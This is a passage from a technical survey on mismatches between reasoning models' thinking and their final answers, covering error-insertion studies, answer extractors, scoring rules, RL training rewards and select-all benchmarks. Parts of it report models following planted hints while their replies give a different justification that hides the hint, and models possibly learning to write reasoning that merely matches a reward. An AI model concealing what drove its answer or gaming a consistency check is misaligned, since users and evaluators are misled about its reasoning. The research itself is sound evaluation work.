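Researchers can also deliberately produce the opposite mismatch. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's thinking and let the model continue. In one example, the thinking ended at $20 because of the error, but the reply gave the right answer, $18.

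On grade-school math, three DeepSeek-R1 models ended their thinking with a wrong result but gave the right answer in the reply in 55–78% of cases. They corrected the error within their thinking less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected 42.7% of the errors in its thinking and gave a right answer after uncorrected thinking in another 20.1%.

Without inserted errors, the mismatch almost disappeared on the same math problems. The thinking was wrong but the answer right in at most 1.9% of responses, and the reverse happened in at most 0.7%. These problems had no answer options, so the figures don't directly give a rate for single-choice tests, but they are about as low as the English rates for Qwen3-32B without pressure.

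Phan and colleagues believe the models detect the error internally without writing about it. They found a direction in the models' activations that distinguishes these recoveries from ordinary right answers. Strengthening it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and weakening it cut accuracy to just above 50%. The models may also redo the sum in the reply. The recoveries continued when the researchers hid the original question, so the models did not need to reread it, but they could still have taken the numbers from their own thinking.

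Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) did something similar with images in *Seeing Is Not Checking*. They tested ten open-weight models on questions each could otherwise answer, but started the model's thinking with a false statement, such as that a black cap was red. They then compared the answer stated in the thinking with the final answer.

Only 34.0% of the 24,451 thinking blocks contained an explicit answer, so the counts here are lower bounds. Of the 2,914 blocks that ended with the false answer, 742 were followed by the right final answer. The reverse, a right answer in the thinking followed by the false one in the output, occurred in only 22 cases. Two models, MiMo-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, produced 469 of the 742 corrected answers. The reply in these cases typically started the task again from the image, as one would expect if a reply is partly a second attempt at the question.

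Whether the output is better or worse than the reasoning it contradicts seems to depend on where the error enters. Phan's and Lyu's teams put a mistake in the thinking but left the question or image intact, so trying the problem again in the reply could only help. When a user disputes a right answer, the objection gives the model a reason to abandon that answer and is still present when the model writes its reply.

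Models also differ in whether a false statement lowers their accuracy more when it appears in the thinking or in the user's message. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false statement from the thinking to the user's message, Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy on questions about everyday scenes rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%.

### Agreement doesn't show what produced the answer

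In most responses the reasoning and the output agree, but the probes of Boppana and colleagues suggested that a model may have settled on its letter before it wrote the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the later text is cut or replaced.

The researchers examined nine open-weight models on seven reasoning tests. At each step, they estimated the probability of the right answer from the model's internal state and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two signals agreed, with both present or both absent, on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the text continued after the internal signal had stopped changing.

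Much of that text made no difference to the answer. When the researchers replaced it with unrelated text, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. When several paragraphs lead to B and the model then answers B, the last few paragraphs might have contributed nothing to that answer.

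The 61.9% doesn't measure how much reasoning is genuine. People also tend to state an answer only after explaining it. The internal signal tracks only the right answer, so it provides little information about how models arrive at wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning often improved accuracy most on the tests where the two signals agreed least.

The reasoning does affect some answers. Islam and colleagues took cases in which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, left the user's message in place, and asked only for the answer. On math problems with figures, 79.2% of the answers became correct. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, only 31.4% did, even though the model had been given its own correct reasoning.

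In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. The models chose the hinted option in 10,506 responses. In 55.4% of these, a keyword search found words related to the hint in the thinking but not in the reply. Both contained such words in 32.4%, only the reply did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%.

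The last group is the hardest to detect, because a response can contain a fluent argument for the wrong option without mentioning the hint that led to it. The group's size is uncertain, partly because the study counts any response that matches the hint's wrong letter, even if the model would have made the same mistake without a hint. The search terms also include common words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of thinking than in a short reply, and a single-letter reply can't contain any of them.

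On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 gave a medical reason for B in its thinking, but the hint pointed to D. In its reply, it chose D and justified it with an argument about diluted urine that appears nowhere in the thinking. Someone who read only the reply would see an explanation that matched the answer.

On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that "the answer key says C" and decided to go with C. Its reply was just "C". This matches the letter the thinking settles on but contradicts the option the thinking supports as correct, so whether a tester finds a mismatch depends on which of the two they compare with the reply. The thinking may well be faithful, since it gives the hint as the reason for choosing C. Young would count this as disclosure in the thinking only, because the reply doesn't tell the user about the hint or the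 case for A.

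## Detecting and scoring inconsistent responses

The number of contradictions a study finds depends partly on the extractor it uses to read the responses. Most extractors return a single letter, which is enough to score a test but discards the information needed to detect an inconsistency.

### What each extractor records

Suppose a question asks which planet has rings, with the options A. Saturn, B. Mars, C. Uranus and D. Venus. The answer key lists only A, but the question is flawed because Uranus also has rings. A model responds: "Saturn has rings, so A is correct. Uranus also has rings, so C is correct. Answer: A." The reasoning supports both A and C, so E = {A, C}, and the final answer is a = A. This is an unresolved choice because the response gives no reason for choosing Saturn over Uranus.

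A tester who uses letter probabilities has to read them after the model's reasoning, because until then the letter has nothing to conflict with. If the tester stops the text after "Answer:", A likely gets most of the probability, so the tester records A and learns nothing about C.

A text-pattern extractor searches the reply for common ways of stating an answer, usually trying the most reliable pattern first. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used this method on 345,600 responses to a multilingual version of MMLU. The program looked for an opening letter followed by punctuation, or a marker such as "B)". If it found neither, it accepted a letter that stood alone on the first line. The main patterns caught 94.1% of responses and the fallback another 4.3%. The program found no letter in the remaining 1.5%.

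The extracted answer also depends on the direction of the search. *SLMJury* (2026) searches from the end of the response, so it takes the last match, as Artificial Analysis does. For the response about planets, this gives A. If the model had left out "Answer: A", a backward search for "is correct" would give C and a forward search would give A. Neither search would show that the model had accepted both options.

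The third kind of extractor is a language model that reads the response and identifies the chosen option. Developers can train a model for this, as with xFinder, or prompt a general-purpose one. *LEMON* (2026), a test on instructional videos, and *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect models that accept images, try text patterns first and use a model for the responses that the patterns don't match. A model can recognize an answer such as "the planet named after the Roman god of agriculture", which no ordinary pattern would match.

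### Extractors that answer the question themselves

Molfese and colleagues used their 1,000 hand-labeled responses to test whether each of these methods returned the same result as human annotators. The eight models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts ranged from loose to strict about answer format.

Traditional extraction methods, which use text patterns or letter probabilities, often underestimated models' abilities. Strict formatting instructions made the letter easier to find but restricted the free-form reasoning that helps a model answer correctly. Extractors based on language models don't need such a strict format, but they made systematic errors of their own.

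To examine those errors, Molfese and colleagues built MMLU-Adversarial, a set of 2,000 deliberately inconsistent items. In some, the reasoning contradicts the final answer, and others give more than one answer. The better extractor flagged only 10.9% of the multiple answers and 1.9% of the contradictions, treating the remaining contradictions as ordinary answers.

These figures measure how well the extractor detects inconsistencies, not how often they occur. Only 23 of the 1,000 ordinary responses had conflicting answers, so missing all of them would change overall accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. That error is acceptable to a tester who only wants a total score, but one who used the same extractor to count contradictions would find almost none, however many there were.

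The extractors fail because they tend to solve the question themselves. If a response supports two options, an extractor that can see the question may return whichever one matches its own answer. This may be why xFinder recorded A, the only true statement, for the response about the cubic function. But A was also the first option the answering model had accepted, so xFinder may have recorded it for that reason instead.

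An extractor that solves the question errs towards the answer key, which inflates the score. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* reports a similar bias in a model that judged whether answers were correct. Human review showed that the model gave too much credit on multiple-choice questions, so the researchers switched to matching text patterns for those.

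Prompts can discourage the problem or make it worse. The extraction prompt in *QVAC Genesis III* forbids the extractor from thinking about what the correct answer should be and tells it to ignore any new questions that the model makes up and answers after the original one. *LEMON* instead has GPT-4o infer the most probable choice when a response doesn't state one. This can recover a paraphrased answer, but it can also assign a letter to a response that never settled on one.

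An extractor may answer the question itself instead of extracting the answer from the response. A tester can check for this bias by giving the extractor some responses that argue clearly for a wrong option and others that reach no conclusion. If it keeps returning the correct option, it has this bias.

### Taking the last conclusion

An extractor can follow its instructions perfectly and still lose an endorsed option. Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R2*, measured how often a model's thinking and answer agree on questions about videos. They had a language model read the thinking and return the letter it concluded, then compared that letter with the final answer. Their main measure covers only the questions a model got right:

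think–answer consistency = right answers whose thinking concludes the same option / all right answers

One question asks what a video-game player sees on leaving a building: (A) a rocket, (B) fire, (C) smoke or (D) his teammates. The model Video-R1 concluded in its thinking that D was the best answer, then answered C. The answer key says C, so the response counts as correct for accuracy but lowers the consistency score.

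If the thinking contains several explicit conclusions, the reader must return the last one. This rule works well when a model revises its answer, but it also treats "C is correct too" as a replacement for A. In the response about planets, the model accepts Saturn (A) and then Uranus (C), so the reader returns C. The final answer is A, so the response counts as inconsistent. If the model had mentioned Uranus first, the reader would have returned A, and the response would have counted as consistent. The endorsement set and the final letter are the same in both cases, and neither result shows that the model accepted two options.

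Taking the last answer is a reasonable way to find the output letter, but not the set of options the reasoning endorses, because accepting a second option doesn't withdraw the first.

The reader also has to return a letter when the thinking reaches no conclusion. The prompt for reading the final answer allows "UNKNOWN", but the prompt for reading the thinking allows only a single letter.

Maaz and colleagues left wrong answers out of their consistency score because a model that is consistently wrong could otherwise look good. When they included wrong answers, consistency rose from 73.6% to 80.4% for Video-R1 and from 81.6% to 86.5% for their own model, Video-R2. Wrong answers were therefore more consistent than right ones. Video-R2's accuracy was 53.0%, which implies that about 92% of its wrong answers matched its thinking. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages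 over 11 tests.

Ovalle and colleagues found the reverse in text questions, where mismatches were more common among wrong answers. The video models may often reach the right letter in a way that their thinking doesn't describe. In the video-game example, Video-R1's thinking included smoke only as a possibility and then supported something else.

### Checking a model reader against people

In *VIDEOP2R*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify the answer that a model's thinking reached, after first checking its accuracy. They sampled 400 responses to multiple-choice questions and asked people to do the same task. The annotators agreed with one another 95% of the time, and most disagreements involved unclear reasoning in which the model seemed to guess. Claude was correct on 386 of the 400 responses (96.5%).

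Whether 96.5% accuracy is good enough depends on how rare mismatches are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses have a real mismatch, and the reader misreads 3.5% of the other 980. Each misreading creates a false mismatch, because the reader returns a letter that differs from the answer. That makes about 34 false mismatches, more than the real ones. If 200 responses had a real mismatch, there would be about 28 false ones, and the count would be much more reliable.

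The reader probably misreads fewer than 3.5% of responses when the reasoning is clear. Jiang and colleagues measured a mismatch rate of 0.5% for one model on one test, which wouldn't be possible if the reader had misread 3.5% of those responses. Most of its errors probably occur when the reasoning is unclear, and a response that accepts two options can easily be unclear about which one it concludes. The check also tested only one answer per response, so it doesn't show whether the reader could recover a whole endorsement set.

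The two video papers give very different results for the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Jiang and colleagues measured a mismatch in 6.3% of its responses, while the figures from Maaz and colleagues imply a mismatch in 44.5% of its right answers. The papers used different prompts and partly different tests, and one counted only right answers. The readers may also have contributed, since a reader that had to return a letter would have created many mismatches if the base model often stopped thinking without a conclusion. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same reader.

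### A procedure that keeps every endorsed option

A tester can avoid most of these problems by asking the reader for a verdict on each option instead of one letter for the whole response.

1. **Find the output letter.** Apply a fixed rule to the reply and allow "none" and "several" as results. Store the letter separately from the reasoning.
2. **Hide the answer from the reader.** Remove the final letter from the text and leave out the key. Include the wording of the options, because reasoning often refers to an option by its content.
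3. **Ask for a verdict on every option.** The choices are accepted, rejected, undecided and not discussed. The reader should quote a few words to support each acceptance or rejection, so that a program can check that they occur in the response.
4. **Form E from the accepted options.** Decide in advance how to treat hedges such as "also plausible" and combined options such as "Both of these".
5. **Look for a preference.** If E has two or more members, ask whether the reasoning explains why one of them is best.
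6. **Compare a with E.** This separates ordinary agreement from contradictions, unresolved choices and reasoned choices. Record an empty E separately.
7. **Audit a sample by hand.** Have two people read each sampled response without seeing the reader's verdicts.

If the model first accepts Uranus and later rejects it, the verdict on C changes to rejected and the verdict on A stays the same.

Withholding the question as well would make it harder for the reader to solve it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* did this with its judge. But without the question, the reader may not understand a phrase such as "this meets the second condition". A tester could try both versions on the audit sample and keep the one that agrees better with human judgments.

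*Beyond Correctness* (2026) offers useful criteria for deciding whether two statements in a response contradict each other. The statements must concern the same thing under the same conditions and be incompatible, and the response must not withdraw either one or offer it as an alternative. For example, a response that derives x = 3, confirms it by substitution and then gives x = 5 as its answer contradicts itself. These criteria cover only the content delivered to the user, so a tester would have to extend them to the thinking channel to catch a case like the tonsil question.

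The audit should include unflagged responses as well as flagged ones, because only the unflagged ones can reveal what the reader missed. Suppose the reader marks 9,000 responses as consistent, and people find 2 contradictions in a random sample of 100 of them. That suggests the reader missed about 180 contradictions, although an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. If the reader had flagged 50 contradictions, its count would be far too low.

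Another test needs no reader. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training method, ACRE, that keeps a model's reasoning fixed, shuffles the options and asks for the answer again. The model should choose the same option in both orders if the reasoning clearly supports it, but if the reasoning supports two options equally, the model may choose between them by position, and its answer may change. The test could therefore expose some unresolved choices that look consistent when a tester compares only the letters.

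Shuffling can also penalize sound reasoning. If the model wrote "so the answer is B", that letter may refer to a different option after the shuffle. The test works best when the reasoning includes an option's content and not just its letter.

### One hundred responses, scored several ways

This example uses invented numbers. A model answers 100 single-choice questions, and a tester determines E for every response. No response that accepts two options gives a reason for preferring one.

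| Responses | Options the reasoning accepts | Output letter | Score per response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | The key | The key | 1 | None |
| 8 | The key and one other | The key | 1 | Unresolved choice |
| 7 | The key and one other | The other accepted option | 0 | Unresolved choice |
| 5 | The key | A different option | 0 | Contradiction |
| 2 | One wrong option | The key | 1 | Contradiction |
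| 18 | One wrong option | The same wrong option | 0 | None |

Accuracy is 70%, because the letter matches the key in 70 of the 100 responses (60 + 8 + 2). In only 60 responses, the reasoning supports the key alone and the letter matches it. The reasoning supports the key in 80 responses, but the letter is wrong in 12 of them. There are 7 contradictions and 15 multiple endorsements.

If a results table reported only the 70%, readers couldn't tell the 60 clear successes from the 10 other right letters, or see that on 12 questions the model accepted the right option but answered with another.

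The 80% figure can mislead because a model could raise it by accepting more options. A model that accepted every option on every question would score 100%. Reporting the average size of E alongside the figure shows when a model accepts many options. Here the average is 1.15, since 85 responses accept one option and 15 accept two.

A reader that keeps only the last conclusion could find anywhere from 7 to 22 contradictions in these same responses, depending on the order in which the model discussed the options it accepted. It would find 7 if the last accepted option always matched the letter in the 15 responses that accept two options, and 22 if it never did. Consistency among the right answers, measured as Maaz and colleagues do, would be 68 of 70 (97%) in the first case and 60 of 70 (86%) in the second.

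### Wrong, invalid or reported separately

After finding inconsistent responses, a tester has to decide how to score them. The choice can change the number of answers marked right, the number of questions counted, or both.

| Treatment | Right answers | Questions counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the letter only | 70 | 100 | 70.0% |
| Mark contradictions wrong | 68 | 100 | 68.0% |
| Mark contradictions and multiple endorsements wrong | 60 | 100 | 60.0% |
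| Leave out contradictions | 68 | 93 | 73.1% |
| Leave out contradictions and multiple endorsements | 60 | 78 | 76.9% |

Marking inconsistent responses wrong keeps every question in the denominator, but the score then measures both how well the model chooses an answer and how well it explains that choice. This marking rule can also be unfair. On the question about planets, a model that correctly accepts both Saturn and Uranus would lose the point, while a model that overlooked Uranus would keep it.

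Excluding inconsistent responses creates a worse problem, because a model can raise its score by being inconsistent on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If this model had also contradicted itself on the 18 questions in the last row of the first table, and still answered them incorrectly, the strictest exclusion rule would leave only the 60 clear successes. Its accuracy would rise to 100% without any more correct answers. Exclusion also means that two models are no longer scored on the same questions.

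Excluding invalid responses is more defensible for statistics that make no sense without a valid option. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) studied how often a model repeats the same wrong answer when it tries a question several times. One model appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test until Althoubi removed the responses that matched none of the options, which left exactly four. Models differ in how often they produce such responses, so keeping them would have distorted comparisons between models. Althoubi also reports every accuracy figure with the share of questions answered, so readers can see how much is missing.

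Many evaluations, including *Promptception* and *SLMJury*, count unreadable responses as incorrect. The effect is usually small but can matter for a single model. In the multilingual test, at most 4.2% of any model's responses had no readable letter. At that rate, excluding those responses would raise an accuracy of 70% to 73.1%, which could be enough to change a ranking.

For an ordinary single-choice test, it is clearest to score every readable letter against the key and report contradictions and multiple endorsements separately, as shares of all responses. A response should count as "invalid" only if it has no single readable letter. A combined score makes more sense when people will rely on the explanation, for example when a doctor reads why a model preferred one diagnosis.

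### Requiring a justification

Some researchers have made the explanation part of the task. In 2025, *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* tested 21 models from three families on GPQA and on 500 questions about AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. Each model had to choose the right option and justify its verdict on every option. Scores were 10 to 45 percentage points lower than when only the final answer was scored.

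Scores will probably fall, because an extra requirement can only remove points. How far they fall depends on how many explanations there are and how strictly the grader judges them. If each of four explanations has an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, all four will be acceptable only 81% of the time. A model could therefore lose many points through small errors about distractors, even if its reasoning always supported the letter it chose.

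Asking the model to justify every option still helps the tester, because the model has to state whether it accepts each one. The tester can then form E without guessing about options the model never mentioned. But the instruction also changes the task, because a model that would normally stop after finding one good option now has to examine the others, and it may accept a second one that it would not otherwise have considered.

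In a smaller experiment, Shamsfard, Saaberi and colleagues (2025, *FarsEval-PKBETS*) asked a model to justify its choices on 100 questions from their Persian-language benchmark. In 43% of cases, the model did not give a fully correct justification for its right answer. If all 100 answers were right, sampling error alone would give a range of about 34% to 53%.

That 43% doesn't measure how often justifications contradict the chosen option, because a justification can support the option and still get a date or a definition wrong. Shamsfard and colleagues describe contradictions as a separate problem, in which a model adds an explanation that conflicts with its chosen option and automatic scoring ignores the explanation.

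*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) similarly scores the final selection and the reasoning separately. On one set of true-or-false questions, the model Gemma gave the right selection but wrong reasoning in about 96% of the outputs where at least one of the two was wrong. Models sometimes guessed "true" or "false" first and wrote their reasoning afterwards. The 96% figure excludes outputs where both were right, so it doesn't measure how common this mismatch was overall.

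On questions with five options, about 11% of GPT-4o's faulty outputs correctly chose "Something else" after wrong reasoning. A miscalculated value usually isn't among the options, so "Something else" can follow from the mistake and still be correct by luck. Such a response doesn't contradict itself, so detecting it requires checking the reasoning for errors.

### How training on right answers creates mismatches

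Developers often train reasoning models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses and receives rewards for good ones. Jiang and colleagues measured mismatches between the models' thinking and their answers after each stage and averaged the results over seven video tests.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
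|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 1.6% | 21.5% |
| VideoRFT | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| VideoP2R | 1.5% | 7.5% |

The usual reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the thinking supports it. Video-R1's response about the player leaving the building would earn the full accuracy reward, even though its thinking argued for the wrong option.

These models use versions of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to one question, and the training method compares each reward with the group's average:

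advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes similar responses more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) shows that rewarding one right answer with flawed reasoning affects the advantages of the whole group. Suppose four of eight responses have the right answer, so each right response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If one of the four had flawed reasoning and deserved no reward, it and the four wrong responses should each get about −0.77, and the other three should get about +1.29. Training therefore reinforces the flawed response when it should penalize it, reinforces the three sound responses too little, and penalizes the four wrong ones too much.

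VideoP2R splits the reward to reduce this problem. The model first writes down what it observes in the video, then reasons and answers. One reward applies only to the observation text and depends on whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges the observations to be enough to support the right answer. A separate reward for answering correctly applies only to the reasoning and the answer.

VideoP2R had a much lower mismatch rate than the other two models, but the split reward may not explain all of the difference, because the models also learned from different example responses. A fairer test would compare VideoP2R with a version trained on the same examples with a single reward. Jiang and colleagues made that comparison for accuracy, where the model scored 58.7% with the split reward and 56.4% with the single reward, but their mismatch comparison used other teams' models. VideoP2R's mismatch rate also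 rose fivefold during reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding agreement directly

Maaz and colleagues made agreement part of the reward. Their model earns points for a right answer, for the required format, and for mentioning the right moments in the video. A language model checks whether the thinking supports the answer, and if it doesn't, the points for the moments fall to zero. The total is

reward = accuracy + format + g × T

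where T is the share of the timestamps mentioned that match a reference, and g is 1 if the thinking and the answer agree and 0 if they don't. In another version, they removed g and added agreement as a separate reward. The table shows averages over 11 video tests, with consistency measured only on right answers.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 51.9% | – |
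| Prompted to reason | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 48.9% | 96.8% |
| With reinforcement learning on accuracy and format | 52.3% | 76.8% |
| With the timestamp reward added | 52.7% | 77.5% |
| With the timestamp reward only if thinking and answer agree | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| With a separate reward for agreement | 49.3% | 98.4% |

Making the timestamp reward depend on agreement raised consistency by 4.1 percentage points and accuracy by 0.3. The separate reward made consistency nearly perfect, but accuracy fell to 49.3%, slightly above its level before reinforcement learning.

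The way the rewards are calculated may explain this. Suppose half of a response's timestamps match, and the separate reward for agreement has the same weight as the others.

| Response | With g | With a separate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, thinking disagrees | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.0 | 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 |
| Wrong answer, thinking agrees | 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 |

With g, the model still gets a higher reward for a right answer. With a separate consistency reward of equal weight, a right but inconsistent response scores the same as a wrong but consistent one. Maaz and colleagues think the model overemphasized consistency and explored too few ways to correct its reasoning. They suggest that much more training data might produce both high consistency and high accuracy, but they didn't test this.

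*OS-Oracle* (2025) uses a similar reward outside multiple-choice questions, to train a model to judge actions on a computer screen. The researchers added the reward after noticing inconsistencies during training.

### Whether the reward changes the answer or only the text

A model rewarded for reasoning that agrees with its answer can still choose the answer first and then write reasoning to match. Hase and Potts's instruction to make the reasoning support the answer has the same loophole.

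How Maaz and colleagues prepared their training examples could encourage this. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each question with the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and discarded examples in which the reasoning and answer disagreed. The model trained on the rest reached 96.8% consistency but was 3 percentage points less accurate than the base model answering without reasoning.

The researchers used the same language model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, to judge agreement during training and to read the thinking when they measured consistency. The trained model could have learned wording that Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B interprets as a clear conclusion but other readers might not. Repeating the measurement with another language model or with human readers would show how much of the gain depends on the reader.

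Accuracy fell to 49.3% with the separate reward, which is some evidence that the reward changed the model's answers as well as its reasoning. If the model had only rewritten its reasoning to fit the answers it would have given anyway, accuracy should have stayed near 52%. Perhaps more answers followed the reasoning, including wrong reasoning. But the reward could also have lowered accuracy by making correctness relatively less important, without giving the reasoning any more influence over the answers.

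Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by replacing a model's thinking with an argument for another option and checking whether the letter changes, much as Islam and colleagues did when they inserted correct reasoning. If training raised written consistency from 77% to 98%, but the letter changed to match the inserted argument no more often than before, most of the improvement would be in the written reasoning.

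ACRE's reward is harder to earn through wording alone, because the model has to choose the same option again after the options are shuffled. The reward is high only when the answer is both stable and correct. Even so, a model could earn it without using its reasoning, by picking the right option both times from the question and the video.

Rewarding agreement between a model's reasoning and its letter could also discourage the model from saying that two options are right. If it writes that both A and C fit and then answers A, a reader that takes the last conclusion may mark the response as inconsistent. The model can avoid this by explaining why A is better or, with less work, by leaving C out. If it leaves C out, a tester would find one endorsed option and a matching letter, even if the model would still accept C when asked about it separately.

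## Select-all-that-apply questions as the alternative

On a select-all question, a model must choose every correct option, so it can give two answers when its reasoning supports two. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such questions. In one example, the model must select the topics that relate to a news item about Bangladesh passing on a tender for 100,000 tonnes of wheat. The options are wheat, barley, grain, retail, money supply and sugar. GPT-4o wrote that the item mentions wheat and that wheat is a kind of grain. It selected both options, but would have had to drop one on a single-choice question.

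In a select-all-that-apply question, the model answers with a set of letters, S, instead of a single letter. This format doesn't force the model to leave out options it accepted in its reasoning. S can still differ from the endorsement set E, because the model may accept an option in its reasoning and then omit it from its answer.

### Five ways to score a set

Suppose a question has five options and the answer key is K = {A, C, D}. A model that selects S = {A, C} finds two of the three correct options and adds no wrong ones.

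| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if S and K are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Precision | Right options selected / all options selected | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Recall | Right options selected / all right options | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Jaccard index | Right options selected / all options in S, K or both | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Per-option credit | Options handled correctly / all options | 4/5 = 0.80 |

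Per-option credit treats the question as five yes-or-no decisions. The model gets credit for selecting A and C and for leaving out B and E, and loses credit only for D.

Other answers to the same question show which habits each measure rewards.

| Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Per-option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| A, C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
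| A, C, D | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A model can get full marks for precision by selecting only the option it is surest of, and full marks for recall by selecting everything. The Jaccard index penalizes both strategies, but it penalizes leaving out a right option slightly more than adding a wrong one. On a question with three right answers, the first mistake scores 0.67 and the second 0.75. Per-option credit treats the two mistakes equally, but it makes high scores too easy to get when most options are wrong. If a question has 15 options and three are right, a model that selects nothing scores 12/15, or 0.80.

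A model can't raise its exact-match score by always selecting few options or always selecting many, which is probably why most benchmarks use exact match. However, a near miss scores zero, the same as nonsense, and a perfect answer gets harder as the list grows. If a model judges each option correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all of five options right 77% of the time but all of fifteen only 46% of the time. Guessing also helps much less than on single-choice questions. Five options can form 26 different sets of two or more, so a random guess among them is right about 4% of the time, compared with 20% on a single-choice question with five options. A model can therefore score much lower on select-all questions than on single-choice ones, even if it knows just as much about both.

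### What SATA-Bench found

SATA-Bench has 1,604 questions from six sources: reading comprehension, toxic text, news, biomedicine, European Union law and biotechnology events. Every question has at least two correct answers, with an average of about 3.6. Most of the sources were collections of documents with topic labels. Xu and colleagues used each document's labels as the correct options and drew most of the wrong ones at random from the remaining labels.

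The human annotators who checked the answer keys could see the original answer and the answers of four language models, which may have biased some keys towards the models' answers.

The researchers told models that each question had more than one correct answer and asked them to reason step by step before listing their letters. Seven small open models couldn't reliably produce a readable list. For these, the researchers skipped the reasoning and selected every letter whose probability was above a threshold tuned on 100 questions.

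The table shows some of the 27 models and a group of non-expert crowd workers. The "average error in number" is the number of options selected minus the number of right ones.

| | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Average error in number | Right number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 | 46.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 | 45.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% | +0.18 | 42.6% |
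| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.2% | 84.6% | 72.4% | −0.57 | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 | 22.1% |
| Crowd workers | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match rate, at 41.8%. Its precision was 87.5%, so most of the options it selected were right, but it often missed others. Of the 27 models, 25 selected too few options on average, and the shortfall grew with the number of right answers. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B tied for the highest precision of any model but omitted more than one right option per question.

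A model that selects too many options on some questions and too few on others can have an average error near zero. GPT-4.1 selected only 0.04 too few options on average, but it selected the right number on fewer than half of the questions.

When o3 selected the right number of options, it chose the right ones about 91% of the time. It got the number right on 46.1% of questions and the whole set right on 41.8%. The 91% rate is high partly because a set of the right size can only be wrong if it both leaves out a right option and includes a wrong one.

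### How much of the problem is counting

Xu and colleagues tried several changes to the questions and prompts on three models. The table gives the averages.

| Version | Exact match | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 33.0% | 84.6% |
| Number of right answers stated | 54.0% | 83.3% |
| Benchmark's average number stated | 27.3% | 76.2% |
| Told to evaluate each option individually | 30.5% | 86.3% |
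| Split into single-choice questions | 45.5% | – |

Stating the number of right answers in the prompt raised exact match by 21 percentage points. The models then had to choose only which options to select, not how many. Without the number, they got 67% of questions wrong, so its absence explains a little under a third of their errors. The true share could be larger, because the prompt introduced the number with "The number of average selected options is", which a model could have treated as an average rather than the number for that question.

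The researchers split a question with three right and six wrong options into three single-choice questions, each with a different right option and all six wrong ones. They counted the original question as correct only if the model answered all three correctly. This raised exact match by 12.5 points. The model no longer has to decide how many options to select, and the right options no longer compete with one another.

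In principle, the two changes test the same ability. If s(x) is how strongly a model supports option x, then a model that knows there are three right answers will pick the correct three whenever

lowest s(x) among the right options > highest s(x) among the wrong options

and it will also answer all three single-choice questions correctly under exactly that condition. The scores still differ by more than 8 points. One likely reason is that splitting gives the model more chances to slip. If it answered each of three questions correctly 80% of the time, independently, it would get all three right only 51% of the time. Seeing the right options together may also help, since they often have something in common.

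Xu and colleagues conclude that models can often identify individual right answers but not how many there are. The results support this, although 46% of responses were still wrong when the prompt stated the number of right answers. In those cases, the model had ranked a wrong option above a right one, misinterpreted the instruction, or given an answer that a faulty key marked wrong.

The instruction to evaluate each option individually didn't help, but the test wasn't fair because the prompt began with "choose the best answer", which suggests a single choice, and the request for "the correct answers" came only later.

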